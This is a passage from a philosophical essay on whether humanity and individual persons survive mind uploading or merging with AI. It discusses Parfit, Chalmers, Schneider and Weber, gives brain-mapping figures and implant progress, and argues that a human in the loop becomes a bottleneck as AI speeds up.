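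Parfit's other famous case, about division, starts from the fact that people have survived with only half a working brain. Suppose that either half of your brain could do the work of the whole, and that surgeons transplanted one half into the body of each of your two identical siblings. Both patients would wake up with your character and seem to remember your life. If only one transplant had succeeded, that patient would have been you. But two different people can't both be you, and neither patient has a better claim than the other, so Parfit thinks it best to say that neither is you.

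It would be strange to fear this double transplant as much as death. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" Your relation to each patient is the same as it would have been if the other transplant had failed. He concludes that what matters is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character that link a person to someone later. Identity is all or nothing, but the links in these chains can be many or few. Parfit (1973) compares this with being somebody's relative. You are either related to a person or not, but a sister is a much closer relative than a fourth cousin.

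### From a person to humanity

Reductionism is easier to accept about humanity than about oneself. Parfit mentions followers of Hegel who thought a nation was a living being, but he takes it as obvious that mankind is not a "super-organism". If humanity is only people and the relations between them, his spectrum for persons has a counterpart for humanity.

Imagine a series of a thousand possible populations for the year 3000. In the first, everyone descends from people alive today in the ordinary way, speaks a language that grew out of a present one, and has grown up with familiar religions, sciences and disputes. The last consists of machines that care about nothing people care about, and whose designers copied nothing from human bodies, brains or writing. Each population in between has slightly fewer human genes and slightly more artificial bodies than the one before, and has learned slightly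 less from us.

Humanity survives in the first population and, on nearly any view, not in the last. If there is always a yes-or-no answer, it might survive in population 611 and not in population 612, although the two are almost exactly alike. A definition doesn't remove the difficulty, because the words in it are vague too. Finneron-Burns requires human bodies, but how much of a body can be artificial? Ord requires a response to moral reasons, but how much of a response is enough? People could pick a number, as in a rule Parfit imagines, under which a stereo is still the same one if its new parts cost less than half the original price. A lawyer might find such a rule useful, but adopting it would be a decision, not a discovery about stereos.

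For populations that fall between clear transformation and clear replacement, "Is it still humanity?" may have no answer. If we knew how these beings descended from us, what they had learned from us and which of our projects they were continuing, we would know everything the question seemed to be about. We would then have only to care about which of these relations hold and how strongly.

Even if it is an empty question whether uploads are humanity, whether they feel anything is a real question. Parfit imagines scientists who know all about a strange creature's nerves and behavior and watch it wriggle after an injury. He finds it incredible that "It is in pain" and "It feels nothing" could be two descriptions of the same facts.

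The division case also applies to groups. Some biologists hold that a species ends whenever it splits, and on Roden's account, uploading half of humanity might produce posthumans even if uploading everyone would not. By Parfit's reasoning, neither result should trouble anyone, because the uploads have the same relation to earlier people whether or not others stay behind.

Parfit argues that if a nation is nothing more than its citizens living together in certain ways, it is less plausible that people have duties to the nation itself and more plausible that they have duties to its citizens. Likewise, people would owe nothing to humanity beyond what they owe to present and future individuals. In his review of the book, *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal* (1989), Robert Adams strongly disagrees with the practical lessons Parfit draws from reductionism. Parfit's conclusion is open to doubt, since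 a couple can agree that their marriage is nothing more than the two of them and their history and still think they owe it some effort.

### Does the argument carry over?

The two ends of a range can differ even when no sharp line divides them. No single grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap, but a heap is still different from one grain. Parfit agrees, since he is certain that he would not be the Garbo replica. So the spectrum is no reason to dread the thousandth population less, even though there is no exact point at which the dread should start.

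A defender of this view needs another premise to show that being humanity does not matter in itself. Parfit supplies one in his Argument from Below, where he claims that if one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter in themselves. He gives the example of a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart is still beating. If the heartbeat is worth nothing in itself, it can't become valuable just because it makes "alive" the correct word for the patient.

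The philosopher Mark Johnston replies that the smaller facts can matter because of what they add up to. Ernest Sosa supports this with an example, which Ralph Stefan Weir discusses in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024). A man loves cubes but has no interest in six-sided solids with square faces. When he learns that this is all a cube is, he should not stop loving cubes. Weir answers with the example of a woman who values amethyst because she believes it magically prevents drunkenness. When she learns that amethyst is ordinary violet quartz, she has good reason to reconsider its value.

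The example that fits depends on whether the original concern rested on a mistake. Parfit makes a good case that our concern for our own survival does, since even people who deny that they have souls tend to react to his cases as if they had them. But people who want humanity to last have seldom believed that humanity has a soul. They have thought of it as people and what people pass on, so they are more like the man who loves cubes. So although reductionism is easier to accept about humanity, it gives people less reason to change what they value.

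Humanity also has no obvious counterpart to psychological continuity. Parfit could single out one relation for persons because the way people look forward to their own futures, or fear them, reveals what they care about. Nobody looks forward to humanity's experiences in this way. Birth, teaching, unfinished projects and a sense of belonging connect humanity's past to its future, and any of these can exist without the others. Frick's isolated generations are born to earlier ones but not taught by them, while AIs that people brought up as their own would be taught by humans but not born to them. Parfit's argument gives no way to weigh these connections against each other. It replaces the question of what humanity is with the question of what is worth continuing, which is clearer but no closer to being settled.

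Finally, Cohen points out that people value some things as particulars. A man would not trade his grandfather's watch for a perfect copy, and Weir wants his own friends and family to be happy, not just people with the same characteristics. If people value humanity in this way, successors that merely resemble us will not preserve what they value.

Parfit's view can allow for preferring the original watch to a copy, because the copy lacks the original's history, and having that history is a real relation to the past. If repairers had replaced half the parts, the owner might feel a little less attached to the watch without having to decide whether it was still the same one. It is harder to feel this way about a friend, because most people think the person who comes home from the hospital either is their friend or isn't. Humanity seems more like the watch, because all its members have died and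 been replaced many times already.

### Olson's criticism

Eric Olson argues in *Parfit's Metaphysics and What Matters in Survival* that Parfit's conclusions rest on an unstated assumption about how many material things there are, and do not follow from reductionism. As Noonan (2024) explains in *The Fission Argument for the Unimportance of Identity Cannot Be Correct*, the assumption is that every region of space and time filled with matter contains a thing with exactly those boundaries. On this assumption, your desk shares its place with something that began at noon yesterday and will end at noon tomorrow, even if nobody touches the desk.

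If there are so many things, then in the division case your body already contains, before the operation, one person who will go on as the first patient and another who will go on as the second. Somebody therefore survives, so the case no longer shows that continuity can matter without identity. It supports only the claim that you need not mind whether the survivor is you or someone who shared your body until the operation. Olson, whom Noonan quotes, thinks most people would find that claim baffling.

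Noonan argues that the division case fails even without the assumption. A man can become a widower because his wife dies in another country, but people don't stop existing merely because of what happens to something else. So if someone would survive when surgeons transplant one half of a brain and destroy the other, someone must also survive when they transplant both. Noonan concludes that there is no good reason to believe that identity doesn't matter.

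Some philosophers still defend Parfit's conclusion that identity does not matter. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Unimportance of Being Any Future Person*, agrees that Parfit's argument does not work as he intended it, but offers a version meant to succeed. Patrone (2017), in *Parfitians as exdurantists*, recommends that Parfit's followers adopt the view that the world contains only momentary stages, none of which exists at more than one time. There would then be no identity over time to matter, but denying that anything exists at more than one time is a lot to accept for the sake of that conclusion.

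It is hard even to say which cases have no answer. Olson's *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings* (2015) examines a later formula of Parfit's. On his first reading, a future person is definitely you if they have both enough of your brain and unique psychological continuity with you, definitely not you if they have neither, and otherwise neither you nor not you. Suppose surgeons transplant both halves of your brain but accidentally erase one. The patient with the intact half is you. The other patient is a different person from the first, and so is definitely not you, yet under the formula there is no answer. A rule for humanity that used birth and teaching in place of the brain and psychological continuity could fail in the same way if the population split and only one branch kept both.

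These criticisms weaken the argument from division more than the spectrum argument. Heaps and nations have vague edges no matter how many things exist. And if the assumption Olson identifies is true, one thing that people might call "humanity" ends with the last biological human and another continues in the uploads. It is hard to believe that much depends on which one the word refers to.

### A dilemma for transhumanists

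Weir uses Parfit's work against transhumanists who hope to replace the brain with a computer. They usually present a posthuman life as something you will live to enjoy. Bostrom wrote a "Letter from Utopia" in the voice of the reader's possible future self. When critics ask why an upload would be you, these transhumanists usually answer that a person is a pattern of memories, values and dispositions, so preserving the pattern preserves the person. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, has called himself "principally a pattern that persists in time".

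That answer is a form of reductionism. If Parfit is right, wanting to survive as a posthuman makes sense only if identity is a further fact, but believing that such survival is possible makes sense only if identity is not a further fact. Weir calls this a philosophical bait-and-switch.

Weir considers several replies. Transhumanists could remain reductionists and insist that survival matters anyway, as Sosa does, but Weir thinks the amethyst example counters this. David Lewis proposed that two people share your body before a division and that both survive it, but he later conceded that on this theory you can rationally want only that somebody continuous with you will exist, not that you will. Transhumanists could instead believe in a further fact and argue that it would carry over to the upload. Weir finds no good reason to expect this, even if engineers replaced the brain one neuron at a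 time, because nobody knows how to tell where a soul goes.

Bostrom writes that preserving personal identity "is not everything", and the best reply to the dilemma builds on this remark. If reductionism is true, ordinary survival also consists only of physical and psychological continuity. A woman who takes medicine to be alive next year is making sure that someone will then have her memories, character and plans. If uploading kept those links equally strong, and if they are what matters, she would have the same kind of reason to upload. Parfit might persuade her to care less about both, but he would not have shown that only the medicine was worthwhile.

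Weir objects that few people would want such a future. He sees no appeal in leaving digital replicas of himself to posterity if none of them is really him. But if reductionism is true, nobody next year will really be him either, in the deeper sense he has in mind, and he presumably still tries to stay alive. His better objection is that someone who values psychological links should prefer changes that keep them strong, and so would have little reason to become a posthuman who shared only a few of her memories. Transhumanists would also have to soften their claim that death is the greatest of tragedies. They could still recommend large changes to people who thought the gains worth some loss of connection.

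The dilemma hardly affects people who care about humanity. They can want humanity to continue without expecting to be there themselves, and they never needed a further fact to explain why they want this.

### The four test cases

On this view, the useful thing to ask about each case is which connections with present people would last.

| Case | Descent by birth | Individuals' memories and character | Culture and projects |
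|---|---|---|---|
| Slow enhancement | Unbroken | Last for each lifetime, as now | Strong between neighboring generations, perhaps weak over thousands of years |
| Merger within a lifetime | Unbroken | Strong at first, perhaps weaker by old age | Strong |
| Uploading within a year | Ends | Strong, if the copying works | Strong |
| Separate AIs | Ends | End | Depends on what the AIs learn from people |

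Slow enhancement and merger keep enough of these connections that "transformation" is a natural word for both. But slow enhancement may still lead to descendants who have almost nothing in common with us, and humanity need not have ended in any particular generation along the way.

Uploading is the case where the question of whether humanity has been transformed or replaced is most likely to be empty. It breaks one connection completely and keeps the others. Whether each upload is the original person may be an empty question too. On the later formula that Olson examines, there is no answer when one future person has your psychology but none of your brain. In 1984, Parfit held that any cause of psychological continuity could be good enough, which would make uploading about as good as ordinary survival if the upload were conscious.

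The separate AIs are near the far end of the spectrum, so "replacement" is the right word unless people brought them up in human culture. But how bad the outcome would be depends on what people lost when the connections ended and whether the AIs had lives worth living, not on which word applies.

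## Whether a person survives uploading

Even if Parfit is right that identity matters less than people think, most people offered an upload would want to know whether they would survive it. The answer also affects how we should judge a scenario in which everyone uploads within a year. If uploading kills the person and leaves a copy, about eight billion people die, and the uploads are successors to a population that has died out. Many of the dead would have agreed only because they expected to wake up afterward. The uploads would not complain, because each would remember consenting and believe that the procedure had worked.

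### How the procedures would work

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes both main methods. In scan-and-copy, technicians would freeze the brain and slice it into thin layers, destroying it. They would record the neurons in each layer, any other parts that matter and the connections among them, then load the results into a computer model of how neurons behave.

In gradual replacement, a tiny device would attach itself to a single neuron and learn how the neuron responds to its inputs. Once the device could imitate the neuron well enough, it would take over the neuron's work, perhaps by radioing signals to a computer outside the skull. Devices would repeat this until no biological neurons were left, and the person could stay awake throughout.

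Uploading might also be done with a harmless scan that leaves the original brain running. Chalmers saw no technology for this coming soon, but the idea is important to the argument about identity.

### Whether an upload would be conscious

An upload with no experiences could hardly be the person who was uploaded. Some philosophers think only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists, including Chalmers, think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but points out that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

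In his main argument, a person's neurons are gradually replaced with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person would then behave just as before, and describe sunsets and headaches in the same words. During the replacement, consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade or remain.

If consciousness vanished suddenly when surgeons replaced a large part of the brain, they could replace that part in ten smaller steps instead, and then divide those steps again. Unless the loss turned out to be gradual, a single neuron would eventually make the difference between a full mental life and none, which is very hard to believe. If consciousness faded, someone halfway through might see only in black and white while sincerely praising the red of a sunset. Chalmers doubts that a conscious person could be so wrong about their own experience, so he concludes that consciousness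 would remain.

The argument works only if an artificial part can copy everything relevant about a neuron, which may be false. The person's reports also can't count as evidence, because by assumption they would stay the same whatever happened to the experience. Someone who thinks consciousness is biological can therefore accept the strange error about the sunset as a consequence of replacing the organ that produces experience. That consequence is hard to accept, though, and the argument gives people who aren't already committed to the biological view a fair reason to expect that a perfect upload would be conscious.

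The philosopher Susan Schneider hopes for experimental evidence. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes her "chip test", in which doctors replace a piece of brain tissue that supports consciousness with a chip and then check whether the patient reports that anything is missing. If the patient reported losing part of their experience, that would show that the chip was no substitute. But a chip that copied the neurons perfectly would also preserve the patient's reports, so the test could not prove that it preserved their experience.

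### Whether it would be the same person

A conscious upload might still be a different person from the one who was uploaded. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and so has the same kind of experiences. If someone killed Chalmers, the twin's survival might be some consolation, but Chalmers would be dead.

In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), Schneider uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* to argue against uploading. In the novel, Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumor and pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but after the scan he finds that he is still in the old one. The android gets his property and legal identity, while Jake goes to a colony on the moon to live out the rest of his life.

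If a person were just a pattern of memories and character, Jake and the android would both be Jake, because they share the same pattern. Schneider thinks this is impossible, since they are plainly two people. She concludes that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, which the man on the moon does and the android does not. In 2012, she and the philosopher Joseph Corabi had made the related argument that an uploaded person would have to jump from brain to computer without crossing the space between, which they called "oddly discontinuous" motion.

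It would make no difference if the scan had killed Jake, because if the android is not Jake while he is alive, it is hard to see how destroying his brain could turn the android into him. One reply is that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely, so the android is Jake only if the original has gone. But this makes the android's identity depend on what happens to another body. Chalmers thinks supporters of uploading do better to treat the case like Parfit's double transplant and say that Jake survives, in the sense that matters, as both the original and the android. This view is consistent, though it gives two people an equal claim to Jake's house and marriage.

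Philosophers have not settled the question. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 38% thought or leaned toward thinking that a person would survive a teleporter that destroyed the body and rebuilt it from new matter, and 31% that the person would die.

Chalmers is more confident that a person would survive gradual replacement. He imagines surgeons replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months. Dave surely survives the first month, and no later month seems different enough to kill him. If one did, we could divide that month's replacement into smaller steps and might find a single neuron whose replacement was fatal. Ordinary cell death might then be killing people unnoticed.

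Changing someone in small steps doesn't by itself show that they survive, since Parfit's surgeons could also turn you into Greta Garbo in small steps. The case for Dave's survival is stronger because his memories and character never change and, if he stays awake, he has a single stream of consciousness throughout. Chalmers is "reasonably confident" that Dave survives. He leans toward thinking that people could also survive scan-and-copy, but he would hesitate to try it.

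### Schneider's warning about merging

Schneider's requirement of a continuous path gives no obvious reason to reject gradual replacement, at least if the new parts stay inside the skull. She and Corabi are still pessimistic about it, and her later work with Turner gives a possible reason for pessimism. Turner and Schneider imagine a product called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If a person is essentially their brain, the customer will cease to exist once too little of it remains, even if the resulting system is conscious and answers to the same name. Schneider called this "brain drain" in a Financial Times article. According to Robitzki's *Scientist: Merging Your Brain With AI Would Basically Be Suicide*, a Futurism news report, the article described merging with AI as potentially "suicide for the human mind".

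Turner and Schneider don't claim to know that people are their brains. They recommend "metaphysical humility", which in practice means adding devices to healthy brain tissue without replacing it. They also want regulators to make sellers explain the dispute about identity to customers, as drug companies have to disclose medical risks. This advice is sensible because someone who follows it can still gain a great deal while avoiding a possibly fatal mistake. By the same reasoning, a merger in which everyone kept a whole, working brain would probably be much safer for individuals than one that slowly discarded it, though very large changes to a person's mind might still be dangerous.

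One argument against the idea that a mind is software is that a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas people exist at particular places and times and make things happen. A functionalist can reply that a person is a program running on a particular machine, and that a running program can also make things happen, such as landing a plane.

### Wiley and Koene's argument

Many people would trust gradual replacement but regard scan-and-copy as death. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who both favor uploading, think it is a mistake to hold both views. Their 2016 paper, *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, connects the two methods through a series of intermediate ones.

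1. *Scan-and-copy.* Technicians freeze, slice and scan the brain, then build an artificial brain from billions of artificial neurons somewhere else.
2. *Shorter distances.* They build the same artificial brain closer and closer to the original.
3. *Instant replacement.* The artificial neurons are now inside the skull, each next to the neuron it has learned to imitate. A master switch makes them all take over at once.
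4. *Fast replacement.* The neurons switch over one after another. To finish in a day, the devices have to replace about a million neurons every second.
5. *Slow replacement.* The devices replace about 10,000 neurons a second and finish in 100 days.

Wiley and Koene assume that every procedure works perfectly and produces the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. Scan-and-copy then differs from instant replacement only in distance, and instant replacement differs from slow replacement only in speed. Even slow replacement moves each neuron's work to a device about 10 to 100 microns away, and over a whole brain these moves add up to hundreds of kilometers.

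If the first procedure kills people and the last does not, the change must come somewhere in between. A sharp limit would mean that people survived at one speed and died at a very slightly higher one. A gradual change would mean that physically identical brains could contain different mixtures of the old person and a new one. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd and conclude that all the procedures have the same result. They believe that result is survival, but their argument is equally consistent with every procedure being fatal.

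Its crucial premise is that if two procedures end in physically identical brains, how each brain came about can't affect whose it is. Chalmers's twin is a reason to doubt this. The twin's brain is exactly like his, yet it belongs to somebody else because it has a different history.

Wiley and Koene anticipate the comparison with a heap of sand, which also has no sharp boundary. They answer that everybody agrees a heap differs from a single grain, whereas people disagree about whether scan-and-copy differs from slow replacement. That is true, but it means the lack of a clear boundary is not evidence for either side.

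The best reply is that one continuous brain exists throughout slow replacement but not in the other cases. Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* starts with ordinary objects. A tree can replace its cells over many years and remain the same tree, but if all its cells vanished and new ones appeared in their place, the result would be a new tree. Weber's explanation is that a lasting object helps cause its own later states. When replacement is slow, the established parts of a brain produce most of what it does next, and each new part gradually becomes established by working with them, whereas if every neuron is replaced at once, new parts produce everything the brain does next.

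Weber illustrates this with an object that has 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part changes per unit of time, then after ten units established parts make up 97% of the object. The figure falls to 85% at five parts per unit, 70% at ten, and zero if all the parts change together. So if a person survives only as long as the same brain keeps supporting their mind, they could survive slow replacement but not instant replacement or scan-and-copy. Some speeds would be borderline cases, but there are borderline cases with trees too.

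The three units are invented, and nobody knows how long an artificial neuron would need to become an established part of a brain. But suppose the artificial neurons shared the work with the natural ones for a month, and then all the natural ones stopped at once. By Weber's reasoning the brain would survive, because the artificial neurons were already working parts of it. Wiley and Koene are therefore probably right that speed and distance don't matter in themselves. Survival depends instead on whether the new parts have worked together with the old ones, a condition that Wiley and Koene leave out and that a brain built from a scan in another room doesn't meet.

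Some people would say instead that the stream of consciousness has to continue. This is a weaker reply, because a general anesthetic interrupts the stream and nobody thinks a different patient wakes up. Wiley uses medical cases to make a similar point in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*. But the anesthetized patient keeps the same brain, so these cases are no objection to Weber.

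Wiley and Koene's argument is also limited to scans used to build a physical artificial brain. Most proposals instead involve running the scan as a computer program, and Brinz (2026) argues in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with the brain. People who expect to survive as ordinary software therefore need a further argument.

### How close anyone is to uploading a brain

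*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which need only match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. A chatbot trained on somebody's diary is a simulation. If a friend asked it about a childhood holiday the diary never mentioned, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would either remember the holiday or say that it didn't.

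The largest brains that scientists have mapped completely, connection by connection, belong to adult fruit flies. One map covers the 139,255 neurons of a female's brain. Google and the research institute HHMI Janelia released another in September 2026 that covers more than 166,000 neurons in a male's central nervous system, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system and developers are using it to play Doom* (2026).

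Only fragments of mammal brains have been mapped. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers identified about 16,000 cells in it but fully checked only 104 neurons.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of the female fly's brain controlling a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the virtual fly walking, turning and grooming its antennae. The model's roughly fifty million connections never change with experience, so the fly can't form memories. A person copied this way couldn't form new memories either, even of waking up.

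The male map inspired many more demonstrations, including one in which a fly brain seemed to play the video game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) writes that "we have not uploaded flies". Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with available code did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained heavily on one track and could not play others.

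Most models also leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Researchers don't yet know which of these details a faithful emulation needs. Engineers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large computer clusters, but these use simplified neurons and can't reproduce a real person's wiring, because nobody has mapped that wiring.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion connections. That is about 600,000 times as many neurons and two million times as many connections as Eon's fly has. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images needed to map a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), though compression could reduce this greatly. Mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and about $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish. Even at $100 per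 neuron, mapping a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion. A simple model of a mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory, and at the same rate per neuron, a model of a human brain would need more than a thousand terabytes.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away". AI has already removed much of the human labor from brain mapping, so faster progress in AI could shorten that timeline.

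Which method arrives first may matter more than when it arrives. Scan-and-copy, which people have more reason to fear, is likely to come before gradual replacement. Researchers map dead tissue, which they can slice and image for as long as they need. Gradual replacement would require devices to observe every neuron in a living brain, and no one has yet recorded even 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings to remain extremely difficult in mammals because of physical limits.

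### When persons and humanity come apart

Suppose that everyone uploads by scan-and-copy and that Schneider is right that people don't survive the process. Everyone alive at the start of the year is dead by the end of it. The uploads carry on the same court cases, half-written novels and quarrels with neighbors. If shared history and culture hold humanity together, then humanity has survived even though all its members have died.

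Conversely, everyone could survive gradual replacement and humanity could still end. Suppose each person then moves into a private virtual world. Over thousands of years they alter themselves a little at a time, until no two of them share a language, a project or any concern for each other. No one has been born or died since the replacement. Each may still be the person who went in, as an adult is still the person who was once an infant, but on most accounts of what humanity is, humanity has ended.

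## Whether merging with AI leaves the human part any role

If everyone who merged with AI kept a whole, working brain, as Schneider recommends, they would avoid much of the danger of uploading. But the AI might still come to do all the useful work, leaving the brain connected but vestigial, like a kiwi's wings.

### The case for merging

In his 2017 blog post "The Merge" (reprinted in The WinePress' *OpenAI's Sam Altman Predicts Man And Machine Will 'Merge'*), Sam Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight over it, so people and AI should form one team. Otherwise, he thought, humans might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. In 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar.

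Elon Musk is more worried that people can express their thoughts only as fast as they can speak or type, which he calls the "bandwidth problem". Scientific American reports that one of his long-term goals is an interface that would let the brain communicate directly with a computer. In 2017 he suggested that merging with machines might save humans from becoming irrelevant.

Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 essay, compares merging with AI to the invention of writing. Before writing, nobody could look back over a thought, so long chains of reasoning were hard to build. The essay predicts that AI will change thinking as deeply, making each person like the head of a company with a thousand expert employees who never sleep. Keeping up with them would probably require some augmentation of the brain, though headsets and earbuds might be enough. The AI could gain too, because a device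 that read people's brains might pick up some of the many things they know but can't put into words. The essay says nobody knows whether any of this would let people keep pace.

In his 2026 TED talk *Why humans should merge with AI*, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix urged his audience to "eat the AI". He compared brain chips to smartphones, which people resisted for a while and then bought. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with," he said (quoted in Center for Genetics and Society, 2026).

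All these arguments assume that a person joined to an AI will be better at something important than the AI would be alone.

### What implants can do in 2026

Noland Arbaugh, who was paralyzed from the neck down in a 2016 accident, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024. Its electrodes sit in his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. He used to work a screen with a stick in his mouth, and now he can move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Vance, in *The Merge*, calls him "the closest thing we have to a cyborg". But the implant only turns his intended movements into commands for a computer, so he and the computer think together no more than a typist and a laptop do.

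Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and more than 30 by late November. The US Food and Drug Administration then allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, which gathers the evidence a company needs to sell a device. Neuralink's implant gives people another way to operate phones, computers and robotic arms. It is still experimental and does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The company is also testing whether it can decode words, and its *Clinical Trials* page lists a future trial for people with severely impaired vision.

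Implants have made some of their most impressive gains in restoring speech. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) describes how people who could once communicate only by spelling out letters can now produce conversational text and natural-sounding speech. This is an enormous improvement for someone who can't speak, but it gives someone who already can no reason to have surgery.

The same is true of controlling a cursor, which people did faster with a mouse than with a brain-computer interface in two separate tests. Engineers measure the speed of an interface in bits per second, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second, against about 10 for its engineers using a mouse. Devices that need no surgery can be much slower. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*,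 people reached about 5 to 6 bits per second with a mouse and less than 0.5 with the brain-computer interface. The two tests measured speed differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Several companies hope to reach more of the brain with less damage. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) argues that even a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, which is enough to steer a cursor but not to follow a thought. Aleph is developing a way to track blood flow with ultrasound instead, and has so far imaged the blood vessels of a living brain in detail through the skull. Constantin's *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October 2026 to read the brain with ultrasound too. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, said at its launch in January 2026 that it would use molecules and ultrasound in place of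 electrodes. According to Fortune (2026), Ray Kurzweil has joined Subsense, whose users would inhale nanoparticles, and told an audience that the aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain. These are mostly plans, and even if they succeed, a better connection would not show that the brain had anything useful to send.

### How the human part could become vestigial

The worry is easiest to see as a sequence.

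1. At first the brain and the AI are good at different things, so together they do better than either could alone.
2. Engineers improve the AI every few months. The brain stays much as it was.
3. The AI overtakes the brain at one task after another and takes those tasks over.
4. The brain's remaining contributions become too small to make up for the delays and mistakes that come with them.
5. Systems that leave the brain out now do better than systems that consult it, so people have a reason to stop consulting it.

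The roboticist Michael Milford gave an early version of this argument in The Conversation in 2017. He imagined an airport guard with an implant that scans thousands of faces and flags possible threats. The guard could help at first, since a tiny change to an image can fool a machine but not a person. In military settings, Milford wrote, the logical job for a human brain is to check that decisions are ethical. But he asked how this would work once the brain was connected to a machine that draws conclusions from more data than any brain can comprehend. He suspected that in the long term there might be less reason to keep people involved.

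This could happen without anyone being hostile to humans. The AI would have to become better than the brain at nearly everything, and the brain would have to be so slow, or wrong so often, that consulting it isn't worth the delay or the errors.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behavior conveys about 10 bits of information per second. They count only differences that affect the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so a fast typist typing ten characters a second conveys about 10 bits per second.

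Memory tasks give similar figures. In 2023 Tommy Cherry set a record by solving a Rubik's Cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds, an example The Transmitter uses to introduce the estimate. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. That is about 5 bits per second over the whole solve, or about 10 if he spent half that time memorizing the cube.

The senses take in about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times the roughly 10 bits per second at which people think and act. Zheng and Meister call the feeling that the mind holds far more than it can express "the Musk illusion". If they are right, a faster connection between brain and computer would carry very little extra information, because the hands and mouth are not the main cause of the delay.

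Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an obvious interest in the matter, objects that the estimate of ten bits per second leaves out the constant exchange between senses and muscles during a complex action, which is part of conscious experience. The objection is reasonable, since a dancer surely experiences more than ten yes-or-no answers a second. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, accepts that there is a bottleneck but puts the limit at up to 50 bits per second. Paradromics' objection does little to strengthen the case for merging with AI, though, because the richness of the dancer's experience doesn't help an AI that is waiting for a decision, and even 50 bits per second is very slow for a machine.

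A better objection is that every measurement so far comes from people using their ordinary bodies. The brain might form plans much faster than anyone can express them, and an implant might read those plans directly. Jiang (2026) regards this as an open question in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* but doubts the gains would be very large. An implant that recorded more of the brain would also pick up words a person was only considering and movements they were about to cancel. The person would still have to choose which of these to endorse, which takes time. An implant that didn't wait for that choice would be faster, but its messages would no longer clearly be the person's own.

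### The cost of waiting for a person

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and 5 of those hours consist of human judgment that the rest of the work has to wait for. Let *h* be the human share of the original time, here 0.05, and let *k* be the number of times faster an AI can do the rest. Then

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, with 5 for the human's part and 95 for the AI's. If the AI becomes 1,000 times faster, its 95 hours shrink to about six minutes. The whole job then takes about 5 hours and 6 minutes, which is 19.6 times faster than before. However fast the AI becomes, the job can never get more than 20 times faster, because the human's part still takes 5 hours. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

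| Speed of the AI's work (*k*) | Time with the human step | Speed-up | Time if the AI does everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 hours | 6.9 | 10 hours |
| 100 | 5.95 hours | 16.8 | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 5.1 hours | 19.6 | 6 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 5 hours | just under 20 | under a second |

When the AI is ten times faster, keeping the person increases the total time by less than half, and a small improvement in quality might justify that. At 1,000 times faster, the person takes up 98% of the time, and a rival system with no human step finishes about 50 times sooner. Keeping the person becomes harder to justify because the rest of the work has sped up, even though the human contribution is no worse than before.

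The formula overstates the problem in one way, since an AI can work on other jobs while it waits. But a person who spends 5 hours on each job can finish only eight in a 40-hour week, however many AIs are waiting. The formula also ignores quality. If human judgment prevented one disaster in every hundred jobs, many people would accept the 5-hour wait.

### What happened in chess

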